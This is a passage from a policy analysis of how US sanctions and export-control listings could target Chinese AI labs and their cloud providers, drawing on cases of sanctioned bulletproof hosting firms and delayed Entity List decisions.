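The Treasury may already have a legal basis for blocking some labs. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the order it used against Aeza covers foreign cyber activity that threatens national security or the economy and involves misappropriating intellectual property or confidential business information. Officials could try to apply the order to the distillation of American models, though a court might not agree that querying a model many times is misappropriation.

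A milder option is the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which restricts American investment but does not freeze assets. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) warns that companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies may be at higher risk of being added to the Treasury's. In June 2026, the Pentagon accused Alibaba of supporting China's military, and Alibaba sued to get off the Pentagon's list.

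With secondary sanctions, the Treasury could warn a Malaysian data centre that it would lose its dollar accounts if it rented chips to a named lab. It could give the same warning to the bank that handles the rent. An operator that borrows abroad has a lot to lose, but the threat is much weaker against a data centre inside China that runs Huawei chips and borrows from a state bank. China could also send the payments through a small bank with no dollar business, as it did with Bank of Kunlun for Iranian oil.

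### Recognising the lab behind the customer

Chip sellers already know who DeepSeek is without an official notice, but they have more trouble spotting companies they have never heard of, including any shells that buy for a famous lab. One of Reuters' sources argued that listing lesser-known companies matters more for this reason, and gave the example of Chinese firms that had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland.

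Renting makes customers harder to recognise, because the supplier deals only with the data centre that serves them. Under the November 2026 rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from China and the other embargoed countries have to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. A customer could still evade the rule by pretending to come from somewhere else. A broader rule could require cloud firms to check every customer that rents more than a certain amount of computing power, wherever it claims to be based.

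Such a rule has a better chance of working than bank screening has had against missile parts, because a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips, often for weeks. Few customers need that much computing power, so a cloud firm could realistically ask each one who owns it, who pays the bill and who will use the model. The cloud firm can also see, at least roughly, how the customer uses the chips.

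Resellers are the weak point. Vejnbender (2025), in *From Darknet to Disinfo*, reports that when investigators asked Aeza about BlackSprut, a drug marketplace on its servers, a co-founder replied that BlackSprut had been a client of one of Aeza's resellers. He may have been making excuses, since Russian authorities had arrested him over the marketplace. But a cloud firm that sells through resellers can really be unaware of who its users are, much as a correspondent bank in New York does not know its respondents' customers. An identification rule would have to make resellers pass on their customers' names.

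Some AI companies already refuse customers without being told to. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers from China and other unsupported regions to companies those regions control, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and subsidiaries abroad could use Anthropic's models to improve Chinese ones. An outside commentator quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called the ban the first formal, public one of its kind by a major US AI company.

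Anthropic's threshold is slightly looser than OFAC's, which is 50 percent or more. Jointco, the hypothetical company whose two listed shareholders together own exactly half of it, would pass Anthropic's numerical test, though the broader wording about control might still exclude it.

A company can impose its own ban without an interagency committee, and the ban can survive a trade truce. But customers it refuses can try a competitor. Anthropic has a commercial as well as a security reason for its ban, because it competes with the labs it excludes. The distillation campaign suggests that determined users evaded the ban, although some of the campaign may have predated it.

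### What sanctioned hosting firms did next

The nearest precedent for blocking a cloud provider is sanctions on "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent out servers, often to criminals, and ignore complaints from police and victims. Western governments have frozen the assets of several since early 2025, so researchers can follow what the firms did afterwards.

| Hosting firm | Blocking sanctions | Business afterwards | Servers seized |
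|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, UK and Australia, February 2025 | Unclear, because of the seizure | 127, the next day |
| Stark Industries | EU, May 2025 | Moved to a Dutch company before the EU acted | More than 800, a year later |
| Aeza | US, July 2025 | Began moving to a new network within 19 days | None reported |
| Media Land | US and UK, and in part Australia, November 2025 | Network still active two months later | None reported |

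Aeza's move is the best documented. Internet addresses are grouped into blocks, which belong to numbered networks. The Treasury listed Aeza on July 1, 2025. According to the security company Silent Push (2025), a registry assigned a new network number to a British company called Hypercore on July 10, and blocks of Aeza's addresses were moving to it by July 20. The new network already held more than 2,100 addresses. In November the United States and Britain listed Hypercore as Aeza's front company (Willkie, a law firm, 2025).

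The earlier model of replacement would count 19 of the roughly 140 days between the two listings as disrupted, or about one day in seven. That is probably too high, because nothing indicates that Aeza's servers went offline while the addresses moved. The company was still operating in December 2025, when the EU had not yet listed it, much as Iranian banks' European subsidiaries had kept operating after American listings.

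The measures against Aeza were not especially weak. The Treasury named two wholly owned subsidiaries that the 50 percent rule would have covered anyway, which helped anyone screening by name. The entries for at least two Aeza managers in OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* also carry a secondary sanctions warning. But Aeza needed a connection to the wider internet more than it needed a US bank. Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that investigates disinformation, told Vejnbender that a German firm, Aurologic, was among those providing that connection.

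Media Land's network also stayed active after the company was sanctioned. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* (2026) analysed a week of internet traffic in January 2026 and found the network scanning other people's computers and hosting websites that imitated delivery companies. Team Cymru sells this kind of monitoring, but its claim is specific enough for other network analysts to check. A sister company, ML Cloud, was also sanctioned. In 2026 its public website named a company with an address and bank account in Hong Kong, according to BTW Media's *ML Cloud and the Russian record behind an ordinary cloud storefront* (2026). A customer who compared that name with the St Petersburg company on the sanctions list might not have been sure they were the same business.

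There are faint signs that sanctions have disrupted Media Land's service. In *EU sanctions Media Land bulletproof hosting operation* (2026), a thread on a hosting forum, anonymous customers complained that servers they had paid for, apparently from Media Land, had stopped working months earlier. One of the servers had been in Latvia. Anonymous complaints are poor evidence, and the customers did not know why the servers had stopped, but this would happen if Media Land had lost suppliers.

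Police action caused Zservers' large, visible losses. Warminsky reports in *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers* that Dutch officers seized the company's machines in Amsterdam after investigating it for a year. They did so the day after the sanctions were imposed, so nobody can tell what the sanctions would have done on their own.

News of the EU's plans leaked nearly two weeks early, and in that time Stark Industries' network assets passed to a Dutch company, WorkTitans (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). WorkTitans then got all its connectivity from MIRhosting, Andrey Nesterenko's company, which had been one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) points out that the EU had not sanctioned MIRhosting. Dutch investigators later arrested Nesterenko over the arrangement, but he denies that the transfer was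 meant to evade sanctions. The security company Recorded Future (2025) concluded that regional sanctions alone are not enough against hosts of this size.

An AI cloud should be harder to rebuild than a hosting company like Aeza, which could reassign its addresses to a new company in days. Ordinary servers are easy to buy, but advanced AI chips are scarce and expensive, and they need a building with a large power supply. Under the old rules, Megaspeed, then a new provider, signed a service agreement with Alibaba's unit Apex in January 2024, and customs recorded its first Nvidia servers that June. It took about another year and a half to reach $4.6 billion of hardware.

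Money partly explains the wait. Companies like Megaspeed usually don't buy chips until they have a guaranteed customer, according to a person close to Alibaba cited by the Hindustan Times. Singapore filings record a prepayment of up to nearly $474 million from Apex to Megaspeed in June 2024. That is about a ninth of the $4.2 billion that Apex reportedly advanced to providers in the region, so Alibaba may have spread its money over several providers. If so, losing Megaspeed as a provider would hurt Alibaba less than losing the business would hurt Megaspeed.

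A lab is easier to rebuild than a data centre. Its main assets are its staff, data and models, and the data and models fit on hard drives. Its researchers could start a new company, as Sugon's staff did with Nettrix. The new lab would still need computing power, so the third premise holds for a lab only as far as it holds for the lab's cloud providers. If several unlisted providers have spare capacity, the lab could move between them within weeks.

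### Approved but not published

The fourth premise has failed in the case that matters most. In 2025 the interagency committee that decides on Entity List additions approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to the two sources in the June 2026 Reuters report. The Commerce Department had published none of these decisions. The sources said the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, and people familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025.

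One source said the companies waiting to be listed included at least 75 Chinese firms in chip production, chipmaking equipment and AI modelling. A third source said officials had also identified, but not listed, dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. BIS did not answer Reuters' questions about the delay and said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

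The sources are anonymous, and some clearly disliked the policy, but parts of their account can be checked. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, found that BIS had gone longer without adding anyone to the list than at any time in more than a decade. President Trump's explanation of the Megaspeed delay also fits the account. The seven companies BIS listed in November 2026 did not include DeepSeek or CXMT.

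An unpublished approval has no legal force, so a supplier can still sell DeepSeek anything that other rules allow. BIS could privately tell individual suppliers to apply for licences, but no other supplier would know. The delay also gives the target time to prepare. Once warned, Stark moved its network in less than two weeks, and DeepSeek has had months since the Reuters report to stock up on ordinary American components or arrange for someone else to buy them. If BIS publishes the listing now, it will probably hurt DeepSeek less than it would have in 2025.

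Cloud providers may be easier to list than famous labs. A small operator in Singapore or Malaysia has no superpower protecting it, and its own government may want to cooperate. Yet the US government took about two years to list Megaspeed and acted only during a domestic scandal, which export control officials cannot plan for. The Hindustan Times reports that earlier in Trump's second term, the administration had backed away from proposed restrictions on Alibaba's cloud business.

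### Published models, Chinese chips and other objections

Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone can copy weights once they are on the internet, and a listing can't remove the copies, so it is the wrong tool if the danger comes from a model that has already been released. Blocking sanctions would forbid Americans to accept services from the lab, but it is unclear whether that would cover downloading a free file. A listing could still affect the lab's next model by restricting its access to the chips needed for training. But a new or unlisted lab could start from the published weights and save much of the cost of catching up.

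Listings may also speed up the development of Chinese chips. Alibaba told investors in November 2026 that its AI revenue growth would slow in 2027 and recover by 2028, and it is looking to its own increasingly sophisticated chips to overcome the limits on remote access. If that forecast is right, the limits will slow Alibaba's growth for a year or two and leave it less dependent on Nvidia. That could be worthwhile to people who think the next two years of AI development are especially dangerous, but others would see it as giving up long-term influence for a short delay. Listing one more lab adds little to the incentive to develop Chinese chips, because the general ban on advanced chips already gives every Chinese developer a reason to buy domestic ones.

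Acting against a cloud provider harms innocent customers more than acting against a lab does. After Dutch investigators seized the 800 servers linked to Stark, customers got a message that their data was permanently lost. Some of them may have been criminals, but Nesterenko argued that closing a Dutch infrastructure company would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is probably right about some of the customers. A hospital or university that rented from a sanctioned AI cloud would be hurt in the same way.

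The Treasury could reduce the damage with a temporary licence that let customers keep paying for a month or two while they copied their data elsewhere. But the lab that officials were worried about could use the same weeks to copy its model. Adding the provider to the Entity List would avoid most of the damage, because its existing chips would keep running, but for the same reason it would do little to stop a training run already under way.

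Another complaint is that officials keep their reasons secret. It remains unclear what findings led BIS to list Apex. Officials may have good evidence that they can't publish without exposing an informant, and they can release it later. A US grand jury indicted Media Land in December 2024, almost a year before the sanctions, but the indictment stayed sealed until July 2026. It alleges that criminals using Media Land and ML Cloud targeted 42 victims in 21 states, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*.

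Keeping the evidence secret weakens a listing outside the United States. A Malaysian data centre operator that does not know what Apex allegedly did cannot look for the same behaviour in its other customers. After the Bank Mellat rulings, a European government that copied an American listing of a lab would also need evidence it could defend in court.

The best-supported objection is that China can retaliate, since that threat has already changed American policy. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in the 2025 truce over Chinese minerals, and then stopped publishing listings. Blocking sanctions on DeepSeek or Alibaba, or on a large Chinese bank that served them, would provoke China much more than an Entity List entry would.

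Washington could lower the risk by starting with small foreign intermediaries, acting with allies, or first building up other sources of minerals, which would take years. Beijing might also tolerate listings more easily if it had agreed to a limit on AI development and the listed company had broken it. It would still be reluctant to give up a lab it regarded as a national champion.
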